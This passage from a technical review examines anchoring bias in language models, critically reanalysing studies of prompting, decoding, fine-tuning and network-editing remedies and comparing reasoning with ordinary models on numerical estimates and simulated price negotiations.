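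When the reviewer has to judge the suggestion itself, it must see the number, but it doesn't need to know who proposed it or which price the user prefers. A fresh copy of the model could receive $64 and $78 as unlabelled candidates, in random order, and compare each with the brief. This removes the user's pressure and the source's authority, though both numbers could still act as anchors. Nobody seems to have tested this method on prices.

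Another option is to limit the review to questions with definite answers, such as whether the price covers the unit cost and falls within the range for premium basics. Ordinary software can check both. These checks would have rejected $10, $100 and $160, however persuasive the new justification was, but would have passed $52 and $78. They can stop an anchor from producing an indefensible price, but not from moving the price within the acceptable range.

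## Prompting, decoding and fine-tuning remedies on two small open models

The techniques so far all change the model's input. With an open model, whose weights anyone can download, researchers can also change how it selects words, or train it further. *An Empirical Study of the Anchoring Effect in LLMs* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025; revised March 2026) tested both approaches alongside four prompts. It is another version of the paper that supplied the fjord and avocado questions. The best remedy, a prompt called Anti-DP, cut the share of anchored questions from 34.7% to 24.7% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but left it at about 40% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both are small models from 2024, far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

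### The SynAnchors questions

The question set, SynAnchors, has 60 questions in the comparison format and 40 in the unrelated-number format. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, drafted questions from human-written examples, and people then filtered them and looked up the true values. They preferred facts that a model is unlikely to have memorised, such as how far the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter (15 cm) rather than its height. A few questions, such as how much you would pay for a cinema ticket, have no true answer, so their "true value" is a typical figure.

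The comparison anchors lie between half and twice the true value, but the unrelated numbers can be much further from it. For example, before the Eiffel Tower question, the prompt gives the number of notifications on your phone as 514.

Huang and colleagues ran each comparison question 100 times with the high anchor and 100 times with the low one. They ran each unrelated-number question 100 times with the number and 100 times without it, and paired the answers. For those questions they measured the relative error:

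$$\text{relative error} = \text{average of } \left|\frac{\text{answer with the number} - \text{answer without it}}{\text{answer without it}}\right|$$

If the model's estimate of how much the tower shrinks is 10 cm without the anchor in the prompt and 13 cm with it, the relative error for that pair is 0.3.

As before, a comparison question counts as anchored if the difference is significant and the anchoring index is above 0.4. An unrelated-number question counts as anchored if the difference is significant and the relative error is above 0.2. The main result is the share of questions that count as anchored.

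### The four prompts

- The *think-carefully prompt* adds one sentence: "Interpret the question carefully and think cautiously." The standard instructions tell the model to answer concisely and avoid full sentences, so it has little room to do any thinking in writing.
- The *background-knowledge prompt* adds a relevant fact that doesn't give away the answer. For a question about how many pieces of plastic packaging UK homes throw away each year, the fact is that the UK has about 27.8 million households. The model can then build an estimate from that fact instead of from the anchor.
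- The *refinement turn* shows the model its answer and says, "Please rethink the above answer and give a more accurate answer." It's a form of self-reflection, though not a neutral one, since it implies that the first answer was inaccurate.
- *Anti-DP* is short for "anti-dual-process", after the theory that people make a quick intuitive judgment and only sometimes correct it by deliberate thought. After the standard conversation, the model has to name its own criteria for the answer "before accepting any given initial reference value" and say how it would judge the quantity if it had no such value. It has up to 128 tokens for this, roughly a hundred words. A last message asks for a more accurate answer based on those thoughts.

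Anti-DP and the "consider the opposite" procedure both prompt the model to question the anchor, but Anti-DP prompts it for independent standards instead of reasons why the anchor is wrong. Anti-DP also keeps the anchor in the context throughout, unlike the withholding methods.

### Changing the decoding or the weights

The decoding remedy is DoLa, which Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, designed to make models more factual. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, and normally only the last one determines the probabilities for the next word. But it's possible to read off provisional probabilities from earlier layers too. DoLa picks the earlier layer that disagrees most with the final one and scores each candidate word $w$ by

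$$\log \frac{\text{probability of } w \text{ at the final layer}}{\text{probability of } w \text{ at the earlier layer}}$$

It chooses only among words with a high enough probability at the final layer, which in the original experiments meant at least a tenth of the top word's probability.

As an invented example, suppose a prompt contains an anchor of 2,500 and the model is about to write the first digit of its estimate. An early layer gives "2" a probability of 0.50 and "7" 0.10. The final layer gives them 0.45 and 0.30. Ordinary decoding favours "2", but DoLa favours "7" because its probability tripled between the layers while that of "2" fell slightly.

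This would reduce anchoring if the anchor acted mainly on early layers and the model's knowledge emerged in later ones. Huang and colleagues found some evidence that the anchor acts mainly on early layers when they traced its influence through Llama. They tried two settings, "low" and "high", which take the earlier layer from the lower or upper part of the model.

The fine-tuning remedy used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. This takes less compute than retraining the whole model and is less likely to damage its other abilities. The training data were the model's own "unbiased conversations", which could mean conversations without an anchor or conversations in which the anchor made no difference. If the training data contained no anchors, it's hard to see how the model would learn to resist one.

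### Results by question type

The first table gives the share of questions that counted as anchored.

| Remedy | Llama: comparison | Llama: unrelated number | Llama: all | Qwen: comparison | Qwen: unrelated number | Qwen: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% | 43.3% | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| Think carefully | 38.3% | 34.3% | 36.8% | 46.7% | 37.5% | 43.0% |
| Background knowledge | 43.3% | 62.2% | 50.5% | 38.3% | 42.5% | 40.0% |
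| Refinement turn | 36.7% | 41.0% | 38.4% | 55.0% | 37.5% | 48.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 38.3% | 25.0% | 33.3% | 43.3% | 27.5% | 37.0% |
| DoLa, low | 36.7% | 38.9% | 37.5% | 43.3% | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| DoLa, high | 38.3% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 40.0% | 35.0% | 38.0% |
| Anti-DP | 19.0% | 33.3% | 24.7% | 34.5% | 50.0% | 40.8% |

The second gives the size of the effect, averaged over questions.

| Remedy | Llama: anchoring index | Qwen: anchoring index | Llama: relative error | Qwen: relative error |
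|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.463 | 0.270 | 0.233 |
| Think carefully | 0.368 | 0.470 | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| Background knowledge | 0.410 | 0.418 | 0.447 | 0.318 |
| Refinement turn | 0.368 | 0.557 | 0.298 | 0.291 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.394 | 0.464 | 0.257 | 0.252 |
| DoLa, low | 0.369 | 0.420 | 0.308 | 0.283 |
| DoLa, high | 0.377 | 0.393 | 0.308 | 0.283 |
| Anti-DP | 0.305 | 0.344 | 0.250 | 0.315 |

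Anti-DP lowered the average index on comparison questions by 23% on Llama and 26% on Qwen. The overall share fell only on Llama, because on Qwen the number of anchored unrelated-number questions rose from 14 to 20 out of 40. Anti-DP brought the 8-billion-parameter Llama's overall share to about the level of GPT-4o, a much larger model, which had a share of 27.3% with no remedy.

Anti-DP had a mixed result on Llama, where the relative error fell from 0.270 to 0.250 but the share of anchored questions rose from 29.0% to 33.3%. Huang and colleagues overlook this when they write that Anti-DP reduced anchoring everywhere except on Qwen's unrelated-number questions.

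The split may be partly because the Anti-DP prompt refers to a "given initial reference value". That value is obvious after a comparison question, but a remark about phone notifications contains no reference value to reject, and the prompt may encourage the model to treat the notifications as one. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the next subsection describes a more mundane one.

They credit the improvement to reasoning, but their prompt also adds a turn and an instruction to set the anchor aside. The extra turn probably isn't what helped, because the refinement turn is also an extra turn, and it raised Qwen's index to 0.557. The experiment can't separate the effects of the other two changes. That would require one version that tells the model to set the anchor aside and answer at once, and another that asks for 128 tokens of reasoning without mentioning the anchor.

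DoLa lowered the index on both models at both settings, by 4% to 15%. These reductions are small, but more consistent than those from any other remedy except Anti-DP. If the anchor acted mainly on the lowest layers, the "low" setting should have worked better, but it did so only on Llama. On the unrelated-number questions, the two settings have identical results to three decimal places on both models. Separate random samples would hardly ever agree that closely, so these results may come from a single set of runs.

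The think-carefully prompt did nothing useful. It lowered Llama's index slightly, raised Qwen's slightly, and raised the relative error on both.

The refinement turn lowered the number of anchored comparison questions from 23 to 22 out of 60 for Llama, but raised it from 26 to 33 for Qwen. In Lou and Sun's experiment, reflection narrowed more gaps than any other prompt on both GPT models, so that benefit doesn't extend to Qwen.

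Background knowledge had its worst result on Llama's unrelated-number questions, where the share of anchored questions more than doubled. The added fact is a possible cause, because it can put another number in the prompt, such as 27.8 million households, which a small model may misuse. The measurement may also be flawed. Huang and colleagues don't say whether the answers without the unrelated number came from prompts that included the background fact. If they didn't, the relative error includes the fact's own effect on the estimate, and a helpful fact would be measured as strong anchoring.

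### Random variation can count as anchoring

In 12 of the 14 tests, the remedy raised the average relative error on unrelated-number questions. Only fine-tuning and Anti-DP lowered it, and only on Llama. The remedies probably caused much of the increase by making the answers more variable, since it is unlikely that nearly all of them made the models more susceptible to numbers from slot machines and phone notifications.

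Random variation alone keeps the relative error above zero, and the error it causes can be large. Suppose the unrelated number has no effect and a model's answers to a question have a standard deviation of 20% of their average. Two answers will then differ by about 23% on average, giving a relative error of about 0.23, the same as Qwen's with no remedy.

The significance requirement gives some protection, because the test uses the average signed difference and pure noise rarely passes. But with the same variation and the roughly 70 pairs left after trimming extreme answers, an average shift of only about 7% would be significant, and the noise would push the relative error over the 0.2 threshold. In a model that gives the same answer every time, the shift would have to exceed 20% to count.

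A remedy can therefore raise the count just by making the answers vary more, without strengthening the anchor's pull. Background knowledge, a refinement turn and Anti-DP all add text before the final answer, and DoLa changes the probabilities from which the model samples. Any of these could widen the spread of the answers. The paper doesn't report that spread, so we can't tell how much of the increase it explains.

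Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, tested the same two models without sampling. They put a slot-machine number before 50 factual questions and recorded the probability the model assigned to each of nine fixed answers. High anchors raised the average estimate on 78% of questions for Llama and 86% for Qwen. Low anchors lowered it on 64% for Llama and 50% for Qwen, the rate expected by chance. Owusu and Feldman caution that in such cases their undirected measure may reflect instability instead of anchoring. The relative error has the same weakness, although the examples Huang and colleagues give of their unrelated numbers are well above the true values, and high anchors shift estimates more reliably.

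A signed measure would avoid most of the problem. The experimenter could average the differences with their signs and count only movement toward the number. Comparing two batches of answers given without the number would show how much difference to expect from chance.

### Dropped questions and missing intervals

A second small model extracted the number from each reply, and the analysis excluded any question with fewer than 30 usable answers. Judging by the published percentages, 58 of the 60 comparison questions remained for each model under Anti-DP. The two missing questions can't explain the drop from 23 anchored questions to 11 on Llama.

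However, Llama's entire gain from fine-tuning could come from two anchored questions dropping out of the usable set. Llama was anchored on 11 of 38 usable unrelated-number questions without fine-tuning and on 9 of 36 with it.

Huang and colleagues give no intervals for the changes. Anti-DP's overall reduction on Llama is 10 points, and a rough calculation that treats the two sets of results as independent gives a 95% interval from a 3-point increase to a 23-point reduction. For the comparison questions alone, the reduction is 19 points, with an interval from 3 to 35. The questions were the same each time, so a paired analysis would probably give narrower intervals. However, Anti-DP's reduction on Llama is the largest in a table with many comparisons, and the largest of many results tends to be partly due to chance.

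The best evidence in the experiment is still for Anti-DP reducing anchoring after a higher-or-lower question, mainly because the average index fell by about a quarter on both models. There is no good evidence that it reduces anchoring from unrelated numbers.

### Why the fine-tuning test was weak

Fine-tuning lowered the overall share by 1.4 points on Llama and 3 points on Qwen. The entire reduction came from unrelated-number questions, but on Qwen the relative error on those questions rose.

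The scoring understates any effect of fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues split the questions into a training set and a test set, then combined the baseline results for the training questions with new results for the test questions, so scores on the training questions could not improve. If a third of the questions were in the test set, a 3-point gain overall would mean a 9-point gain on the questions the fine-tuned model answered. Scores on the comparison questions barely changed (0.394 both times on Llama, 0.463 and 0.464 on Qwen), so either few of them were in the test set or the training did not improve the model's answers to them.

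The training set was also tiny, since SynAnchors has only 100 questions in total. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, used the same method on a different bias, with about 30,000 examples. They asked Qwen3-32B to forecast the next number in a series where each value was some fraction of the previous one plus random noise. The model overreacted to recent values, most strongly when the fraction was zero and the last value carried no information about the next.

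Each training example paired a series with the forecast that a perfectly rational forecaster would make. After training, the model's measured overreaction on series it hadn't seen was 84% to 90% closer to zero at the two ends of the range, and no longer statistically significant. The training cost a few hundred dollars.

The result shows that fine-tuning can change how much weight a model gives to a number in its prompt, if the training examples contain the tempting number along with the right response to it, although overreacting to the last value in a series is different from anchoring on a number from a slot machine. For an irrelevant anchor, the right response is the model's own answer without the anchor, which is easy to obtain. An experimenter could collect these baseline answers for thousands of questions, add a random number to each prompt, and train the model to give the same answers.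 No published work seems to have tested this on numerical estimates, and fine-tuning on SynAnchors appears to be the only training method that anyone has tried on numerical anchors.

Researchers have tried the idea on multiple-choice questions, where it is called consistency training. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compared four such methods on two small models. All four made the models less likely to follow a cue in the prompt, whether the cue was right or wrong. The effect appeared mostly when the cue came before the answer options, as it had in training. If the same happens with numbers, a model trained to ignore a number from a slot machine might also ignore an expert's forecast, and a number in an unfamiliar position might still anchor it.

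### Editing the network directly

Other researchers have looked for the parts of a network that respond to an anchor and reduced their influence, without any training. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* found that low and high anchors act through largely the same pathways, so a single edit might reduce the effect of both.

Takenami (武並), Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMにおけるアンカリング効果の機械論的理解と軽減* ("mechanistic understanding and mitigation of the anchoring effect in LLMs"), tried this on simulated price negotiations between two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, with the seller's opening price as the anchor. The model has 2,560 attention heads, components that determine which earlier words it draws on. The researchers picked the ten heads whose attention shifted most from the opening price to the buyer's own target price when the buyer was warned that the seller would use anchoring. They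 then cut those heads' output to a hundredth.

The buyer's score is 1 if it pays its target price, 0 if it pays its maximum acceptable price, and negative if it pays more.

| Buyer | Ordinary seller | Seller told to use anchoring | Same seller, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | −0.09 | −0.55 | −0.34 |
| Ten random heads damped | −0.10 | −0.56 | −0.35 |
| Ten chosen heads damped | −0.03 | −0.42 | −0.26 |

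Damping random heads made no difference, so the choice of heads mattered. However, damping the chosen heads also helped the buyer a little against an ordinary seller, so the gap between the buyer's scores against ordinary and anchoring sellers fell only from 0.46 to 0.39. Scores varied so much between the 130 test negotiations that chance could easily produce a change of that size. A plain warning in the prompt, with no heads damped, reduced the gap to 0.25.

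In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a broader edit on a group of judgment biases that includes anchoring, though they don't report anchoring separately. They compared the model's internal activity under prompts that encouraged or discouraged a mental shortcut, then subtracted the difference while the model was answering. This lowered the bias score by about 28%, averaged over a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Llama lost almost no general ability, but Qwen's scores fell by an average of 19 points across 25 tests of general ability. Subtracting a random direction instead reduced bias nearly as much, so most of the improvement may have come from disturbing the model in general.

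## Reasoning models compared with ordinary models, and long thinking with short

If deliberate thought weakens anchoring, reasoning models should be less anchored than ordinary ones, but the main studies have produced conflicting results. Of the models Huang and colleagues tested, two reasoning models were anchored on the fewest questions. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models lost less when a seller opened with a high price. But in October 2026 Kraishan found that reasoning did not reduce bias overall and that every model tested showed anchoring.

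These results conflict less than they seem to. The two favourable studies compare models that differ in more than reasoning, and the main comparison in the unfavourable one combines anchoring with five other biases. There seems to be no published experiment that switches thinking on and off in one model and measures numerical anchoring on enough questions to detect a moderate change.

### Eleven models on the same questions

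Huang and colleagues tested eleven models on their SynAnchors questions. For six of them, the table shows the share of questions that counted as anchored and the average anchoring index on the comparison questions.

| Model | Type | Comparison | Unrelated number | All | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Reasoning | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% | 0.321 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 0.278 |
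| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% | 0.340 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary | 48.3% | 20.0% | 37.0% | 0.475 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% | 0.394 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Ordinary | 47.7% | 67.5% | 57.1% | 0.618 |

Excluding GPT-4o, the ordinary models ranged from about 35% to 61%, much worse than the two reasoning models, though model size may contribute to the gap. Qwen3-235B has about 30 times as many parameters as the Llama and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion, and a larger model can answer more questions from memory, whatever the anchor.

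Size makes a large difference even among models that don't reason. In the Llama family, the share fell from 57.1% with 1 billion parameters to 34.7% with 8 billion. GPT-4o's share was about 10 points lower than GPT-4o-mini's. The reasoning models' shares were only 2 and 5 points lower than GPT-4o's, so a difference in size or knowledge could easily explain the gap.

GPT-4o is the best comparison in the table, but a different company trained it on different data. The gaps are also small: DeepSeek-R1 was anchored on 25 of 100 questions, Qwen3 on 22 of 100, and GPT-4o on 27 of 99. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on the gap between Qwen3 and GPT-4o is 12 percentage points either way.

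Qwen3 may also have benefited from the scoring, which counts only statistically significant gaps. To save money, Huang and colleagues ran the model 30 times per question instead of 100, and with so few runs a gap has to be about 1.8 times as large to be significant. On the average index, which doesn't have this problem, Qwen3 was barely ahead of GPT-4o (0.321 against 0.340).

The study would have been much more informative about reasoning if it had also run Qwen3-235B with its thinking mode off, because model size, training data and knowledge would then have been the same in both runs.

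### Reasoning buyers in price negotiations

Takenami and colleagues come closer to a fair comparison by pairing QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba developed from Qwen2.5, with Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of the same size. They also compared OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, with GPT-4o.

In each negotiation, one model sold an item from an online marketplace and another model bought it. There were 161 items, and the researchers ran each one twice under three conditions:

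- Neither side received instructions about anchoring.
- The researchers told the seller to open above its target price, but left the figure to the seller.
- The seller received that instruction, and the researchers also warned the buyer about the tactic.

QwQ and Qwen2.5 both bought from Qwen2.5, and o1 and GPT-4o both bought from GPT-4o. The buyer scores 1 if it pays its target price and 0 if it pays its maximum acceptable price. The same group later used this score to test edits to attention heads. The shift is how much the score drops when the seller uses anchoring.

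| Buyer | Score against an ordinary seller | Drop against an anchoring seller | Drop with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ (reasoning) | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

QwQ's drop was more than a third smaller than Qwen2.5's. For one item, an apartment that the seller hoped to rent out for $2,550 and the buyer hoped to rent for $1,530, the average drops would cost Qwen2.5 about $290 and QwQ about $190. The difference between the two models is statistically significant, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.24.

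Without a warning, o1 did no better than GPT-4o. The same kind of calculation suggests that o1's drop was at most about 0.04 smaller than GPT-4o's, a tenth of the effect. Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less prone to anchoring, but without a warning, only one of the two they tested was.

Both reasoning models did significantly better than their ordinary counterparts when the buyer received a warning. The warning halved o1's drop and eliminated QwQ's, but reduced GPT-4o's only from 0.38 to 0.32. This suggests that warnings and extended reasoning work well together, a combination few other experiments have tested. However, the experiment did not include a warned buyer facing an ordinary seller. If a warning makes a reasoning model bargain harder with every seller, some of its apparent resistance to anchoring comes from tougher bargaining in general.

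o1's tougher bargaining also makes the paper's examples harder to interpret. In one negotiation over the apartment, the seller opened at $2,850 and a warned GPT-4o agreed to pay $2,400, while a warned o1 got the price down to $1,950. o1 paid less in 35 of 50 such pairs with the same opening price. But it also paid less when the seller wasn't told to use anchoring, so a lower final price doesn't by itself mean a smaller shift.

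The result for QwQ is the best evidence in these studies that reasoning training can reduce anchoring. But it compares two sets of weights, and QwQ's later training may have changed its negotiating style as well as how long it thinks. The anchor, a high opening price, is also unusual because it is a bargaining move that the buyer can answer. A seller told to open high may also concede less later. The result may therefore not apply to a single estimate made after seeing a number from a slot machine.

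### How Kraishan varied the amount of thinking

Kraishan tested dual-process theory's prediction that if deliberation corrects intuitive biases, more thinking should reduce bias. The experiment used 30 short business decision scenarios, five for each of six biases: anchoring, framing, loss aversion, escalation of commitment, availability and confirmation bias.

The seven models came from four families, each with a reasoning version and an ordinary one for comparison:

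- Claude Haiku 4.5 appears as two models, one with adjustable thinking and one that never thinks.
- GPT-5.1 appears once, and serves as its own comparison with thinking off.
- DeepSeek-R1, which always thinks, is paired with DeepSeek-V3.
- The thinking version of Qwen3, which also always thinks, is paired with the ordinary Qwen3-Instruct.

The Claude and GPT-5.1 comparisons therefore use the same weights with thinking on and off. The DeepSeek and Qwen comparisons use different weights, so they have a milder form of the problem in Huang and colleagues' table.

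Each scenario had a control version and a version that introduced the bias, for example by adding a number to the prompt. The reasoning models ran with limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens, and the ordinary models ran with thinking off. Kraishan sampled every combination ten times and added a third version of the anchoring scenarios that instructed the model to restate every number, for a total of 12,350 calls.

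#### The score

Models answered by picking a numbered option on a scale of 7 or 11. The score for a scenario is

$$s = k \times \frac{\text{average option with the bias added} - \text{average option in the control}}{\text{number of options} - 1}$$

where $k$ is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score always means a shift in the direction expected of people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model picks option 5.0 on average in the control version of an 11-option anchoring scenario, and 6.6 when the prompt contains a high anchor. The score is 1.6 / 10, or 0.16.

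This score divides the difference between an anchored answer and a baseline answer by the length of the scale, whereas an anchoring index divides by the distance between two anchors. A score of 0.16 could therefore mean a weak pull from a distant anchor or a strong pull from a close one. The score works for comparing models on the same scenarios, but it isn't comparable with the indexes from other studies.

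#### The limit requested and the tokens used

A token limit is only a ceiling, and companies treat it differently. Kraishan sent every request through one service, OpenRouter, and recorded how many reasoning tokens each model actually used. The averages were:

| Limit requested | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
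| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Claude stayed within its limit but never came close to the higher ones. For GPT-5.1, the service converted each limit into a general effort setting, and all three settings produced about the same small amount of thinking. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 had no enforced limit. They kept thinking when the limit was zero, so Kraishan excluded those runs, and at a limit of 1,024 tokens they went over it in 79% and 52% of calls, respectively. No model's average amount of thinking rose by more than about 42% between the limits of roughly 1,000 and 8,000 tokens, so plotting bias against the requested limit would exaggerate the difference in how much the models thought.

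Kraishan therefore tested whether bias fell as the number of tokens used increased, on a scale where each doubling counts as one step. For Claude, going from 0 to 437 tokens is almost nine steps, while going from 437 to 620 is half a step. The Claude result is almost entirely a comparison of some thinking with none, and so is the GPT-5.1 result. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 used only 4% and 9% more tokens at the highest limit than at 1,024. Most of the variation in their token use did not come from the experimenter's limits, so any link between tokens and bias in those models would be a correlation.

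That leaves very little evidence on how long thinking compares with short thinking. The longest average for any combination of model, limit and scenario was about 3,400 tokens, and Kraishan makes no claims beyond that range.

### No reliable drop, and a small gain from restating the numbers

The main comparison averages the size of the shifts over all 30 scenarios, regardless of direction. On that measure, the reasoning models were slightly more biased than their ordinary counterparts in all four families. The average difference was 0.031, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to 0.074, so it could be due to chance. The shifts did not reliably shrink with more tokens in any model.

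Anchoring was the only one of the six biases that clearly went in the same direction as in humans. All seven models showed it, with an average score of 0.163 (95% interval 0.111 to 0.215), or about 1.6 options on an 11-option scale. When Kraishan tested anchoring separately, more thinking did not significantly reduce it.

The instruction to restate the prompt's numbers lowered the average anchoring score by only about a tenth (0.015, p = 0.057). The score fell in all five scenarios, by 0.004 to 0.036, and an average reduction of 0.016 with the same spread would have been significant at the 5% level. A test that counts only how many scenarios improved could not have reached that level, because even five out of five gives p = 0.063.

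Kraishan points out that one line in the prompt lowered anchoring in every scenario, while no amount of thinking did. But neither effect was significant, and thinking could have lowered anchoring by the same 0.015 without the study detecting it. These results therefore don't establish that restating the numbers works better than thinking.

### Could the study have found a benefit?

Kraishan concludes that anchoring is "as strong at the highest deliberation observed as at none", but the data don't support a claim that definite.

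The pooled comparison can barely detect a change in anchoring, because only five of its 30 scenarios test for it. If thinking had halved the anchoring score and left the other biases unchanged, the pooled average would have fallen by about 0.014. Eliminating anchoring would have lowered it by 0.027. Both changes are small compared with the interval around the pooled result, which is 0.084 wide. The pooled average also depends heavily on loss aversion, where models moved in the opposite direction to people by an average of 0.586.

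The separate test of anchoring has only five scenarios. In the pooled comparison, the effect of reasoning varied between scenarios with a standard deviation of about 0.12. If it varied as much between the anchoring scenarios, reasoning would have to lower the anchoring score by about 0.145, almost 90% of the whole anchoring effect, to give a significant result. It may well vary less, which would make the test more sensitive, but the test could still easily miss a reduction of a quarter or a third.

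Some results lean towards a benefit from reasoning. In two model families, the reasoning version was no more anchored than the ordinary one. Qwen3 with thinking had the lowest anchoring score of the seven models (0.11), and Claude Haiku 4.5 without thinking had the highest (0.20). This is weak evidence, since the gaps could be chance and Qwen3-Instruct lost some of its anchoring answers because it gave a quantity instead of an option number. In the pooled result, by contrast, reasoning models did slightly worse.

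The signed scores are also compatible with longer thinking reducing anchoring. Averaged over the six biases, they became significantly more negative in Claude and GPT-5.1 as the models used more tokens. Kraishan describes this as a drift further from human behaviour, which is right for biases that were already negative. But anchoring was positive, so a negative shift would reduce it. If anchoring had shifted by the same amount as the average, thinking would have lowered it by about 0.05 in Claude and 0.07 in GPT-5.1, a third or more of the average effect. However, anchoring may not have shifted at all, since changes in loss aversion or framing could account for the whole drift.

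The study shows that reasoning models still anchor. All four had positive anchoring scores, including two that used well over a thousand tokens per answer, so users can't assume that turning on thinking stops irrelevant numbers from affecting the answer. It remains unclear how much thinking reduces anchoring, if at all. Kraishan released the scored data and token counts, so other researchers could at least calculate the difference in anchoring for Claude and GPT-5.1, each of which has the same weights with and without thinking.

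### Low and high effort in a late-2026 model

Jhang comes closest to testing how thinking effort affects anchoring in a current model, having run Gemini 3.8 Flash at low and high effort on the same 50 factual questions. The table gives the anchoring index with one estimate and with five.

| Anchor and format | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, one estimate | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Irrelevant, five estimates | 0.08 | −0.01 |
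| Informative, one estimate | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Informative, five estimates | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The irrelevant anchors had almost no effect at low effort, so extra thinking could reduce it only slightly. Effort made a bigger difference with the informative anchors, which the prompt attributed to a reliable reference source. At low effort the answers moved about a fifth of the distance between the two numbers, and at high effort they hardly moved.

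That difference is too uncertain to rely on. When the model gives one estimate, the 95% intervals overlap slightly, at 0.13 to 0.32 for low effort and −0.21 to 0.16 for high effort. When it gives five estimates, the gap shrinks to 0.08. Jhang treats all these figures as descriptive because the model already knew most of the answers at both settings. About a seventh of the high-effort anchoring runs also came from a later session, so the runs didn't all take place under the same conditions.

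Even if the difference is real, more thinking may have helped Gemini rely on its own knowledge over the reference source. The source was always wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a model that already had the correct answer was right to disregard it. That is useful, but it is different from resisting a number that carries no information.

Jhang's other models don't establish whether thinking affects anchoring. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, had a far higher index for irrelevant anchors than GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which both ran at medium effort. But Qwen3-8B is also a very small model that got far fewer of the screening questions right, so the comparison has the same confound as Huang and colleagues' table, in a more extreme form. The interval for its index is also wide, from about −0.2 to 2.2.

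A model's knowledge can affect anchoring far more than whether it reasons. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, OpenAI's reasoning model gpt-oss-120b was unaffected by anchors on general-knowledge questions, but its estimates of invented quantities nearly matched the anchors. Naming the anchoring experiment in the prompt didn't help. The anchoring index for invented quantities was between 0.90 and 0.96 without the name, and between 0.98 and 1.01 with it.

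### The same weights on related tasks

Several studies use tasks that resemble anchoring to compare the same model with and without thinking. Their results suggest that thinking doesn't reliably help a model discount bad information in its prompt.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measured how much sources with different kinds of supporting evidence influenced the answers of Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-32B. Sources with impossible statistics influenced the models about as much as sources with valid ones. The gap was at most 0.03 on the study's influence score for every model, with or without thinking. Sources with a bad methodology had almost no influence, so the models' failure to discount bad evidence was specific to numbers.

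Thinking even made some models more responsive to how a source was presented. In Qwen3-32B, the advantage of a plausible-looking source over a bare one rose from 0.11 without thinking to 0.24 with it. The advantage also grew slightly in Sonnet and Opus, but shrank slightly in Haiku. A number from an authoritative source is a common kind of informative anchor, so thinking may not protect a model when that number is wrong. However, these results measure a source's influence, which is different from a shift in a numerical estimate.

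*Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) measured accuracy instead. With no extra information in the prompt, turning on thinking raised accuracy by 9.9 points in a Qwen model and 13.0 in Tencent's Hunyuan. With irrelevant information added, Qwen's gain was still about 9 points. With misleading information, the gain fell to 2 or 3 points, and when there were two misleading items, Hunyuan did worse with thinking than without it.

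If numerical anchors work the same way, thinking would still help when the prompt contains a stray number, but would help much less when a wrong number is presented as evidence. Gemini 3.8 Flash showed the opposite pattern with one estimate, where high effort mainly reduced the influence of the informative anchors. The tasks are too different, and the Gemini result too uncertain, to say which pattern is more typical.

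### An experiment that could settle it

A proper test would run every question on the same weights with thinking off, with brief thinking and with long thinking. Each setting needs its own baseline answers. The questions should be ones the model can't answer from memory but can reason about, so that an anchor can shift its answers and the model has some evidence it can use to reduce the shift.

The experimenter also has to record how many tokens the model uses. Companies offer token limits, effort levels or an on/off switch for controlling thinking, and these don't correspond to one another. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), which compared the same weights with thinking on and off, reports average reasoning tokens for this reason. Long thinking should mean tens of thousands of tokens if the model uses that many on hard problems, rather than a limit of 8,192 that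 it never approaches.

The number of scenarios matters most. If the effect of thinking varies between scenarios as much as it did in Kraishan's pooled comparison, an experiment would need about 120 scenarios to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.03 reduction in anchoring, roughly a fifth of the effect. The study had five, but with ten samples per combination, 120 would still take only a few thousand calls per model.

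## Why the anchor can survive reasoning

An anchor affects how a model processes a prompt before it writes anything, and it moves the answer most when the model has no strong answer of its own. Researchers have measured both effects only in models that answered immediately, so the claim that they explain why anchors survive long reasoning is an inference. There is also direct evidence that reasoning models follow suggestions in a prompt without mentioning them, but it comes from multiple-choice questions. Training on problems with checkable answers may also give models little reason to discount a stray number, though this is still a conjecture.

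### The anchor acts before any reasoning is written (measured)

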